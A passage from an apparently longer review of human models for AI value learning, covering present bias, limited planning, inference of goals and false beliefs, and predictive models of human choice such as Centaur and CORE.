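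Evans and colleagues checked whether such conclusions are sensible by asking people to judge the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the walker choose the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 participants had not seen any earlier choices and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the learner ranked the same three explanations highest. Temptation seems to become the leading explanation only when an observer has other evidence of what the person wants, such as the office worker's statement that she wants to save.

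The third experiment provides weaker evidence. Of 50 participants who saw the walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 54% thought she preferred the café. This is close to the learner's 59%, but with so few participants, it can't be distinguished from an even split. Agreement with human judges shows that the inferences are natural but doesn't establish that they are correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

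The learner is also built on the assumption that the reward before discounting is what the walker really wants, which makes every lapse a mistake. In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Evans asks whether someone who promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead is showing a bias or valuing the moment.

### How common and how strong present bias is

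Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries. In the US version, participants first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and the later amount then changed based on their answers. Another question delayed both payments by a year to test for present bias. People discounted the future in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one of the inconsistencies the survey tested for. The most common, at 40%, was discounting gains more than losses.

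Differences between countries explained no more than 20% of the variation in overall discounting and 8% of the variation in present bias, so nationality predicts neither well. Discounting was stronger where inflation was very high, which is reasonable, since $550 in a year may then buy less than $500 today. An observer who overlooked inflation would mistake this for impatience. The money was hypothetical, and participants answered all the questions in one survey, so the study has no observations of anyone abandoning a plan.

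*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates of b from experiments with real rewards, in which participants split a reward or a task between an earlier and a later date at various rates of exchange. The average was about 0.95. It was 0.98 to 0.99 for money, which is hardly any present bias, and 0.88 to 0.91 for tedious work.

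Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers had selectively reported results showing present bias. Two methods of correcting for this put the figure for work at 0.90 and 0.93, but a third raised it to 0.99. Only nine studies had measured work. A larger meta-analysis, Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives firmer support. It combined 86 studies and estimated b at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards (95% interval 0.64 to 0.86). Present bias for work was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume.

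In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) measured people's choices about both money and work, and found very little inconsistency over time for money and considerably more for work. The likely reason is that people do not have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone who takes $100 today may save it, or may need it to avoid borrowing, so the choice reveals little about when they want to enjoy the money. An hour of dull typing, by contrast, is unpleasant at the time they do it. Participants with more present bias about work were also more likely to want a binding commitment, which suggests that the measure captures a real self-control problem.

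### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from a different kind of task, in which people name the immediate sum they value as much as, say, $50 in a month or in seven years. Their answers imply a lower yearly rate of impatience for longer delays. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether this pattern appears even without a delay, using the same idea as Oprea's mirrors for gambles. Participants valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%, which they would receive at once, instead of $50 in 12 months. The right answer is $30.64, whatever a person's attitude to waiting.

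Participants undervalued amounts that shrank only a few times and overvalued amounts that shrank many times, so their apparent impatience fell as the number of steps grew, 86% as steeply as it did with longer delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to these answers, b was 0.85, which would normally count as clear present bias. People whose errors on the shrinking amounts were larger in one direction also tended to lean that way on the delayed amounts, with a correlation of 0.34.

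Like the mirrors for gambles, these may have confused online participants, but a second line of evidence does not rely on them. Enke and colleagues asked other participants how sure they were of their valuations of delayed payments, and repeated some of the questions. Among answers that people were sure of and repeated exactly, the fall in impatience was only 10% as strong as among the rest. Doubt was also associated with more hyperbolic choices about food-delivery vouchers, which some participants actually received.

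Some present bias for money seems to be genuine rather than a result of difficulty, but much less than the shape of the discount curve suggests. When the team delayed both payments by four or six months without changing the gap between them, the implied yearly impatience fell by three to four percentage points. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised it.

An observer who fits k to such valuations will mistake difficulty with arithmetic for a preference for earlier rewards. As with the phone insurance, the right help depends on which of the two is behind the person's choices. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

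### What to fix in advance

The evidence is strong enough to build reversals into a human model, at least for food, work and other things that people experience immediately. The average estimates of b also limit how much present bias can explain. Ignoring ordinary discounting and random error, present bias overturns a plan only if the later reward is less than 1/b times as large as the immediate one. With a b of 0.75, the later reward can be up to a third larger, and with 0.94 only about 6% larger. If the office worker values the savings twice as much as the pleasure of the lunch, average present bias cannot explain why she keeps buying it. The observer would have to suppose that her b is below 0.5, or look for another cause.

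Her b may well be far from the average, and it may differ between lunch and money. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (2022), Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students, but a student's bias for one was only moderately correlated with their bias for the other. Features of the task other than its wording also matter. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far more present bias when their decision was certain to take effect. Many experiments carry out only one of a participant's decisions, picked at random, so they may underestimate the bias in everyday life.

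A sensible human model would therefore give b a wide prior for each kind of reward, centred close to 1 for money and lower for food and work, and narrow it using the person's choices. The value of k from money tasks is a poor choice for a fixed setting because it changes with the length of the delay and the difficulty of the question.

How far people foresee their own lapses is also uncertain. In an experiment Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published in 2019, participants chose to do less tedious work than they had predicted. Modellers can represent partial foresight with a second parameter, the b a person expects to have, which lies between her true b and 1. Requests for commitment are an unreliable measure of this foresight, because Mariana Carrera and colleagues reported in 2022 that making people more aware of their present bias can reduce their demand for commitment. An office worker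 who never asks for help with her lunches may have no problem with them, or she may expect each week that she will bring food from home.

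## Limited planning and mistaken beliefs

People can fail to get what they want even without present bias. The office worker may not think on Sunday about what she will eat on Wednesday, or she may wrongly believe that soup cooked on Sunday is unsafe by Wednesday. In either case she would eat at the café, but that wouldn't show that she prefers it.

Nobody can work out every consequence of their choices. With four options at each step, there are about a million possible sequences of ten steps and more than a trillion of twenty. The Boltzmann model is usually applied as if people had worked out all the consequences correctly and then made random errors in choosing.

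### The best use of limited thinking

Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people make the best use of their limited capacity for computation. Ho and Griffiths describe it as maximising expected utility subject to the costs and limits of thinking. In a simple version, a person adopts the way of thinking m that maximises

E[reward from the plan that m produces] − E[cost of the thinking that m requires]

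where E is the average over everything that might happen. The cost can stand for time or effort. Unlike a list of biases, the theory predicts which shortcuts people should take in a new situation, given the rewards and the costs.

In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues tested the idea with a task that makes planning visible. Participants moved a spider three steps through a web. Four arms led out from the centre, and each forked before its last step, which made eight routes. Each of the 16 circles along these routes hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four amounts equally likely. Before moving, participants could click on circles to reveal the amounts, but they had to wait three seconds for each click. In the basic version they had to click outwards from the centre.

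Without any clicks, every route is worth 0 on average. Clicking on the first circle of an arm reveals a gain half the time, and the participant can then take that arm. If it reveals a loss, she takes another arm. The click adds (5 + 10)/4, or 3.75 points, on average. After a gain of 5, a second click would add 1.25 points on average, and after a gain of 10 it would add nothing. After a loss, a second click in a new arm is again worth 3.75. If three seconds of waiting are as bad for her as losing 2 points, and she considers one click at a time, the theory predicts that she will stop at the first gain and continue after a loss. Psychologists had already proposed stopping at the first good-enough option as a rule of thumb, called satisficing, and in this example the rule follows from weighing the value of each click against the wait.

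Callaway and colleagues compared participants' clicks with those of an optimal planner, which also considers what several clicks could achieve together, and with 48 combinations of rules of thumb. Over four experiments, people's planning was broadly consistent with the optimal planner, and they changed their strategy when the reward structure changed. No single rule of thumb fitted them throughout. But they were biased towards examining circles in the order the spider would reach them, which the theory did not predict. The participants' routes alone would have shown little of this, because there are only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible click sequences.

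People can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem before they start to plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had participants find their way through mazes on a screen and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. In their theory, the value of a mental map is the reward from following the plan it leads to, minus the effort of keeping each obstacle on the map in mind. If keeping an obstacle in mind takes as much effort as walking one step, it is worth including a wall that would force a six-step detour, but not a wall in a corner that no sensible route passes. Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including under the theory. An observer therefore can't assume that a person rejected every option in plain view. If the office worker walks past a shortcut every morning, it may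 be missing from her mental map.

### How far ahead people plan

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions, which leaves plenty of room for planning.

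Their model of a player quickly scores a position with a weighted count of features such as three pieces in a row. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides and dropping branches with low scores. It plays like a person because its scores contain noise and it overlooks some features at random on every move. After being fitted to games among 40 people, it predicted 40.8% of held-out moves on a board with up to 36 free squares. Thirty observers who tried to tell its play from human play were right only 55.4% of the time.

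The model also matches data it was not fitted to. The size of its tree predicted how long people took to move, with an average correlation of 0.35. The team tracked the eyes of ten people, and the squares they looked at resembled the squares the model searched, with a correlation of 0.54. This is good evidence that people search something like a tree.

Another 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Between the first session and the last, their estimated planning depth (the length of the best line in the tree) grew by about one move, and they overlooked fewer features. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and the team attributes 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, depth also grew by roughly one move per hundred games.

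Another 30 participants planned about 0.6 moves deeper with 20 seconds per move than with 5, as one would expect if depth measures thinking, but they played no better. In the fitted model, they overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search.

### Judging a game before playing it

Most everyday decisions are more like playing a game for the first time than for the hundredth. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how more than 1,000 people reasoned about 121 board games, almost all new to the participants. The games differed in board size, the number of pieces in a row a player needed, and other rules. In some, a player who completed a row lost.

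Before playing, 238 participants estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. The team's model, the Intuitive Gamer, estimates both by simulating about six complete games. The simulated players look only one move ahead. They score each move by how much it helps their own row and blocks the opponent's, then choose with some randomness. The model's estimates explained 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, about as much as possible given the noise in the data. A version that searched about five moves deep explained 65%, and one with players who moved at random explained 47%.

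The team then had 302 people play some of the games once each against other beginners. The one-move model predicted their 9,892 moves better than either alternative, giving the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the deep-search model gave them. It fitted less well in games where completing a row loses, and late in a game deeper search predicted moves about equally well. Collins and colleagues tested only board games of a familiar type, so it is uncertain how short-sighted people are in other new situations.

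Players could also offer a draw, and they accepted 83 of 142 offers. An exploratory analysis suggests that they were willing to keep playing from slightly worse positions when other people had rated the game as fun. An observer who assumed that players wanted only to win would have attributed some refusals to bad planning.

A depth of one move for beginners seems to conflict with the four to six moves that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated. Practice may explain some of the gap, but the estimate also depends on how depth is defined. In the four-in-a-row model, noise builds up along each line, so the later moves are only vague plans, and the search often continues after the decision has settled. A rule that stops the search earlier lowers the estimated depth. Depth still grows with experience under that rule, so this finding is better supported than any particular number of moves. Depth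 also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles in which people collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solves some puzzles, but in others it leads to a dead end and the player must plan up to eight gems ahead. An observer who assumes that a person always plans to the same depth will therefore be wrong about some of her decisions.

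### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

Suppose the office worker goes to the parcel depot after work, finds that she needs identification, and goes home. Going without identification is one of the worst actions available to someone who wants her parcel, so under the Boltzmann model it counts as evidence that she wants something else, perhaps bread from the bakery next door. A human observer would guess that she had planned only as far as the depot.

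Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, turned this second kind of reasoning into an algorithm. Their human model is a person who searches a little, acts on the result and then searches again. Each time she needs a plan, she draws a random budget, the number of situations she will consider. She then examines situations one by one, favouring those with a low total of

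f = cost of getting there + estimated remaining distance to the goal

The probability that she examines a situation next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ measures how haphazard the search is. When the budget runs out, she follows the plan that leads to the last situation she selected. She plans again only when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer infers the goal as follows:

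1. Draw a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and a plan that is still empty.
2. When the person acts, move every hypothesis forward one step, running a new limited search only where its plan has run out.
3. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what the person was just seen to do.
4. If a few hypotheses come to hold most of the weight, copy the good ones, drop the bad ones, and try some changes, such as a different goal or a new plan from the point where the prediction went wrong.
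5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its probability.

The main demonstration is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, in which each key opens one door. In one run, the character uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but it needed to fetch two other keys first and can no longer reach the gem. The algorithm still infers that the character wanted the blue gem, because a planner that searched only a few steps ahead would have opened that door. In another run, the character passes a key it will need and has to turn back for it. The algorithm switches to the correct goal when the character turns back. The Boltzmann observer continues to favour the yellow gem, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely random error.

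In a pilot study, eight people judged ten such runs. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the algorithm's answers with the true goals of simulated characters, some optimal and some limited. After a quarter of each run in the gem maze, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases. The Boltzmann observer did so in 33%, which is chance with three gems, because it has to compute the best action in every situation and had not finished after 250,000 steps. A version that saw the runs in advance, and so knew which situations to concentrate on, scored 44% at that point and 80% after three-quarters of the run, when the algorithm was still at 74%. Modelling limited planning therefore gave accurate answers earlier and with a fraction of the computation, but its later answers were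 not always more accurate. On runs by five real people, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases after three-quarters of the run. It had only three goals to choose from, far fewer than people might have in daily life.

### Inferring how much a person thinks

The algorithm above assumes a typical search budget. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer each person's budget together with her goal. In their example, a walker goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, and she goes to the blue star. Since the true values of the stars are the same in both mazes, the Boltzmann model predicts the same choice probabilities. Given one choice of each star, its best estimate is that she likes them equally.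 A model with a search budget can recover both her preference for the orange star and the reason she missed it, which implies that a hint at the first turning would help her.

Write n for the number of search steps and P(n) for the probability that she stops after n. The chance of action a in situation s is then

P(a | s) = Σ P(n) × P(a | s, R, n)

summed over all budgets. For any proposed reward function R, a computer runs the search and records after each step how likely every action would be if she stopped there. It then adjusts R and P(n) together until her observed actions are as probable as possible. Trying every budget up to 20 takes no longer than trying 20 alone, because a long search passes through all the shorter ones.

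In a test on five simulated walkers with budgets from 1 to 20, the method recovered the budgets almost perfectly. A fitted Boltzmann model gave all five walkers similar rationality parameters. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors come from the inferred rewards. If so, the walkers' rewards were harder to recover than their budgets, even though the simulation matched the model's assumptions exactly.

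Tests on people support the model's inferred budgets more than its predictions. In online chess, the inferred budget increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. But the model predicted 44.2% of moves, barely more than the 43.8% predicted by a rival that varied how much the search explores. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, Jacob and colleagues found practically no difference in accuracy. Everyone in these games was trying to win or to be understood, so neither test shows whether the method can infer an unknown goal from real people's behaviour.

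Search budgets also leave out people's constant use of familiar routines as a shortcut. A person crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without considering a friend's bicycle. Cundy and Filan warn that an observer who overlooks this could conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis. Their human model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole routines as well as single actions, and the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of routines that could have produced her behavior. They tested it on records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. Allowing for routines greatly improved the guesses about which article a player was trying to reach. But the number of combinations grows exponentially, so the method works only for small problems.

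### Acting sensibly on a wrong belief

Someone can plan perfectly and still act badly because she is wrong about the world. Suppose the office worker arrives at a cold office and sets the thermostat to 30°C. She may like a very hot room, or she may want 21°C and wrongly believe that a higher setting heats the room faster. In fact, the heating runs at full power until the room reaches the set temperature. She would choose 30°C in either case, so her choice gives no reason to favour one explanation over the other.

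Her later behaviour can help distinguish the wrong belief from a love of heat. If she turns the dial down when the room reaches 21°C, she probably had the wrong belief. If the probability of her doing this is 0.9 under the wrong belief and 0.1 under a love of heat, seeing it once turns even odds into nine to one in favour of the wrong belief. An observer could also ask her to warm a meeting room to 21°C as quickly as possible. If she sets that thermostat to 30°C as well, her own taste cannot be the reason. The observer could also explain how the heating works and see whether she changes the setting.

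The observer assigns a probability to each pair of a goal and a belief. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each pair by the probability of each of the person's actions, given that goal and her belief at the time. The paper then assumes, for simplicity, that the person knows the true state of the world. This is useful when she knows more than the observer, because her actions then reveal facts about the world as well as what she wants, but it rules out mistakes. The value learner of Evans and colleagues allows for one kind of mistake, a false belief about whether a restaurant is open. The thermostat example involves another kind, a false belief about dynamics, the transition probabilities that describe what actions do.

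Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer false beliefs about dynamics in two stages. They first watch a person perform tasks whose goals they know, and look for the dynamics under which her actions would make the most sense. They then keep those believed dynamics fixed and infer what she wants in a new task. The human model is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

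This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, except that T describes what she thinks her actions do. V(s) is the logarithm of Σ exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions, a softened version of the highest Q(s, a). The computer searches for T in the first stage, where R is known, and for R in the second, where T is known.

The first stage needs more than one known task. If a person only tries to reach one target, the belief that every button leads straight there would justify anything she presses. Several targets rule out such beliefs. A prior that keeps T close to the real dynamics can also help.

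In simulations, people with mixed-up controls moved around a grid of 49 squares. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that they knew what the buttons did, failed to recover their rewards. A two-stage method that first inferred their beliefs about the controls, then used those beliefs to infer rewards, succeeded. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Errors in the assumed dynamics can therefore seriously distort the inferred rewards, and the error bounds discussed later address how much.

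Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often. The dynamics that best explained their actions were those of a slower game with weaker forces. The computer used these dynamics to work out where each player expected a button press to take the craft, and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully far more often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

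The inferred dynamics were useful, but the players may not have believed in them. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort, as Ho and colleagues' participants did when they left walls off their mental maps. Explaining the physics would help a player with a false belief but not one who lacks time to think. The experiment also tested only whether the method could infer where players wanted to go next, so the evidence that it can recover whole reward functions comes from the simulations.

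### Whether costs can explain anything

The main objection to resource rationality is that a theorist who can freely choose the costs of thinking can make almost any behaviour optimal. If the theorist assigns zero cost to the thinking behind a foolish habit and an enormous cost to every other way of thinking, the habit maximises reward minus cost. No observation can support such a theory, because it would fit any observation.

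Felso argues in a doctoral dissertation that seemingly poor planning may be optimal given the costs an individual feels, which can include an extra cost for looking further ahead. In the clicking task that Callaway and colleagues used, a model with several personal costs explained people's planning better than simpler models did. This result alone does not answer the objection, because a model with more adjustable costs can fit more kinds of behaviour.

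A better answer is to measure the costs separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain. The clicking task does this in part, because the experimenters set the three-second wait, but they still had to estimate how much participants minded it. Researchers can also measure thinking time. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players think for longer when more thinking is worth more, as the theory predicts. Researchers can then estimate a person's costs in one task and apply them unchanged to a second, where the theory's predictions could prove wrong. The theory has already failed in one respect, since no cost in the original model explained why people preferred to search forwards.

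Value learning needs these measurements because the same choice can result from a strong dislike of mental effort or a weak interest in the reward. A participant who never clicks gives up 3.75 points on average, so either she finds clicking too much effort for that gain or she hardly cares about points. Paying ten times as much per point could distinguish the two, because someone who cares about the money would probably start to click. If the office worker signs the first phone contract she sees, she may be short of time or may not mind losing $50 a year. If an observer already knows from her other decisions how much she minds spending an hour comparing options, her quick choice is evidence of how much the money matters to her.

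## General models trained on many experiments

The human models described so far each cover one part of how people choose, such as risk, delay or planning. The office worker's day involves all of these, as she decides about lunch, insures her phone and walks to the parcel depot without identification. Combining the separate theories by hand would require rules for when each one applies, so some cognitive scientists instead train a single model on choices from many experiments.

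### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known model of this kind in *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They assembled a dataset, Psych-101, of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session in plain English, including the instructions, options, feedback and responses. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, training it further on these transcripts to predict the responses. Llama's own parameters stayed fixed, and training adjusted only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

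The table gives average scores. The score for each choice is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
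| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first row, the team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted choices better than the rival models, which included a version of prospect theory and several models of learning from reward. A score of 0.44 means that a model typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, and a score of 0.56 means 57%.

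The other rows test transfer, which matters more for value learning. The familiar task in the second row is the two-step task, a standard test of planning. A player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other's. Suppose a ship flies to the other ship's planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who acts on habit picks the same ship again, while someone who plans picks the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Centaur was trained on the spaceship version, and it also predicted choices in a version with magic carpets.

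The team also simulated Centaur in three tasks to test whether it behaves like people when it responds to its own earlier choices. In one, a slot-machine game with one or six free choices, Centaur earned about as much as people and tried unfamiliar machines about as often. In another, the two-step task, its runs ranged from pure habit to pure planning, as people's do.

### CORE, a much smaller model

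Centaur has 70 billion parameters, so its success says little about which psychological principles produce the behaviour. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a model called CORE from a few established principles and gave it only 452,608 parameters. Its input is again the transcript of a session, converted into speech sounds, each represented by a list of numbers. For each sound, a layer of the model carries out three operations on a memory, H:

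prediction error: v = x − H′Ak

writing: H = H′A + Bvkᵀ

reading: y = Hq

Here x is the current input and H′ is the memory from the previous step. The key k works like a label for what the layer stores, and the query q determines what the layer retrieves.

- **Associative memory.** H is a grid of numbers that links keys to stored values. Reading returns every stored value in proportion to how well its key matches the query, so similar situations bring back similar contents.
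- **Prediction errors.** The layer stores v, the difference between the input and what the memory already predicted for that key. An input that the memory predicts perfectly adds nothing.
- **Context-dependent forgetting.** A contains factors between 0 and 1 that shrink old contents, and B contains learning rates. The model computes both, along with k and q, from the current input, so it can forget slowly during a game and quickly when a new one starts.
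- **Layers.** Six such memories sit on top of one another, each adding its output to its input. A final step turns the result into a probability for each button the participant could press.

As a simplified example, suppose memory holds a single number for the left slot machine, 40 points, with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. Forgetting reduces the old value to 36. If the machine now pays 60, the prediction error is 24. The model adds half of this error to the stored value, which becomes 48. CORE itself stores patterns learned from transcripts, so no single entry represents a payoff.

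Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. On held-out sessions, it predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The average scores over all held-out choices were 0.44 for CORE and 0.65 for Centaur. However, the comparison gives CORE an advantage because it had trained on other sessions of every experiment in the test, while some of the experiments were new to Centaur. The team had also rewritten the transcripts. CORE has not been tested on entirely new experiments, whereas Centaur has passed several such tests.

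Removing one part of CORE at a time shows how much each contributes. Reducing its six layers to one weakened the model by far the most, followed by removing forgetting. Storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors made the least difference, although prediction errors are among the best-known ideas in the psychology of learning.

### The effects that CORE misses

Binz and Schulz also simulated participants with CORE and checked whether the results showed the effects that the original studies had reported. It reproduced 50 of 67:

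| Domain | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from reward | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 |

Several of CORE's errors involve behaviour that a value learner would need to predict correctly. In one of three two-step experiments, CORE did not show the sign of planning that people showed, and in another it did not reproduce the increase in planning that clearer instructions produced. Binz and Schulz note that CORE has no planning mechanism, so a value learner that used it as a model of humans might mistake a planned detour for a habit.

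Three of the four misses in the risk domain come from one study, in which people learned about options by sampling them. People preferred the option that won more often, even when the options had equal value. This fits BEAST's assumption that people rely on small mental samples. The fourth miss is the finding that people take fewer risks in a setting that encourages loss aversion. CORE also missed a context effect in consumer choice, in which adding an inferior third product shifts people towards quality over price.

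These counts are approximate. Six of the missed effects went in the right direction but were not statistically significant. Some of them are also unreliable in people, appearing in only 65% to 85% of samples redrawn from the human participants.

### Prediction without explanation

Centaur's success has drawn objections from cognitive scientists who model mental processes. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it is a model of behaviour and not of cognition, because it specifies no mechanism. They note that the preprint presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition and that the *Nature* version softened this claim.

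Their more damaging point is that Centaur rules out almost nothing. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to retrieve simply because time has passed. A fine-tuned language model could learn either pattern if the data contained it, so Centaur gains little support from fitting the patterns people actually show.

Binz and colleagues do report a test that Centaur fails in the way people do. In one experiment, participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur's predictions were right 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones, and the original participants had also predicted human players more accurately. This answers only part of the objection from Orr and colleagues. It shows that training on human data made Centaur's behaviour human-like, but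 they ask whether anything in its design would have prevented it from learning inhuman behaviour.

A related worry is that Centaur uses shortcuts. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn that Psych-101 may contain hidden regularities that help a model predict responses without reproducing the process behind them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, they gave other language models a description of the two-step task without fine-tuning them on human choices. Some matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur, with differences that were not always statistically significant. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence of a human-like mechanism. Their behavioural comparison covers only this task, so it cannot show how much of Centaur's overall advantage comes from shortcuts.

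CORE partly addresses these criticisms. Its design imposes some limits. For example, without new experience, an association in one of its memories can only fade. Researchers can also remove a principle and see which effects disappear. Without layers, CORE reproduced only 22 of the 67 effects. But training determines how it computes keys, learning rates and forgetting, and nobody has a theory of those calculations. Binz and Schulz say that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not.

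Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, avoid training on human choices. They had a language model generate thousands of everyday problems, such as judging from its salt and fat content whether a food is healthy, and trained a network to solve them accurately. The network matched human behaviour across 15 experiments and often predicted individual responses better than established models. When people extend a straight-line relationship beyond the examples they have seen, they tend to guess too low, and so did the network. Because the network was trained to answer correctly and not to imitate people, its similarity to them is better evidence that human errors come from adapting to ordinary problems. The approach also makes the goal explicit, but that goal is always accuracy, and a value learner has to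 consider many possible goals.

### How rational language models expect people to be

General-purpose language models are easier to obtain than Centaur, and an assistant built on one will interpret its user's behaviour using whatever model of people it has learned. In 2024 that model of people was far too rational. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which of two gambles a person would choose, it nearly always picked the one with the higher average payoff. On the 9,831 problems that Peterson and colleagues had collected, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with it. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions were less rational but no closer to what people did.

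The assumption also appeared when the models inferred preferences from choices. In a test with 47 decisions about sweets, they judged how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a nearly rational observer and at 0.97 with people's ranking. So people also interpret others as more rational than they are. This weakens the tests in earlier sections that checked a value learner against human judges, because an algorithm can agree with people and share their mistake.

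Tests of newer models mostly examine how the models themselves choose, which is a different question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models respond more like people in tasks about preferences but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product. Every model chose the premium version more often when the wording presented the purchase as a treat, as people do. According to the theory being tested, people do this because they care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where this could be measured, only 26% of model and wording combinations showed both changes. Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and earlier human experiments, not with people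 answering the same questions.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant seems to make it worse at predicting human responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared models before and after this training on Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The assistants predicted less well in nearly every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the models without this training kept improving. The differences were small on average and largest in reasoning and language tasks. Further training can also improve predictions, since Centaur predicted responses in new tasks better than the model it came from, by 0.28 standard deviations.

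### Simulated people

If a model could stand in for people, researchers could test a value learner on thousands of simulated users before any real person relied on it. The most ambitious model of this kind is the digital twin, a language model that is given one person's earlier answers and responds as that person would.

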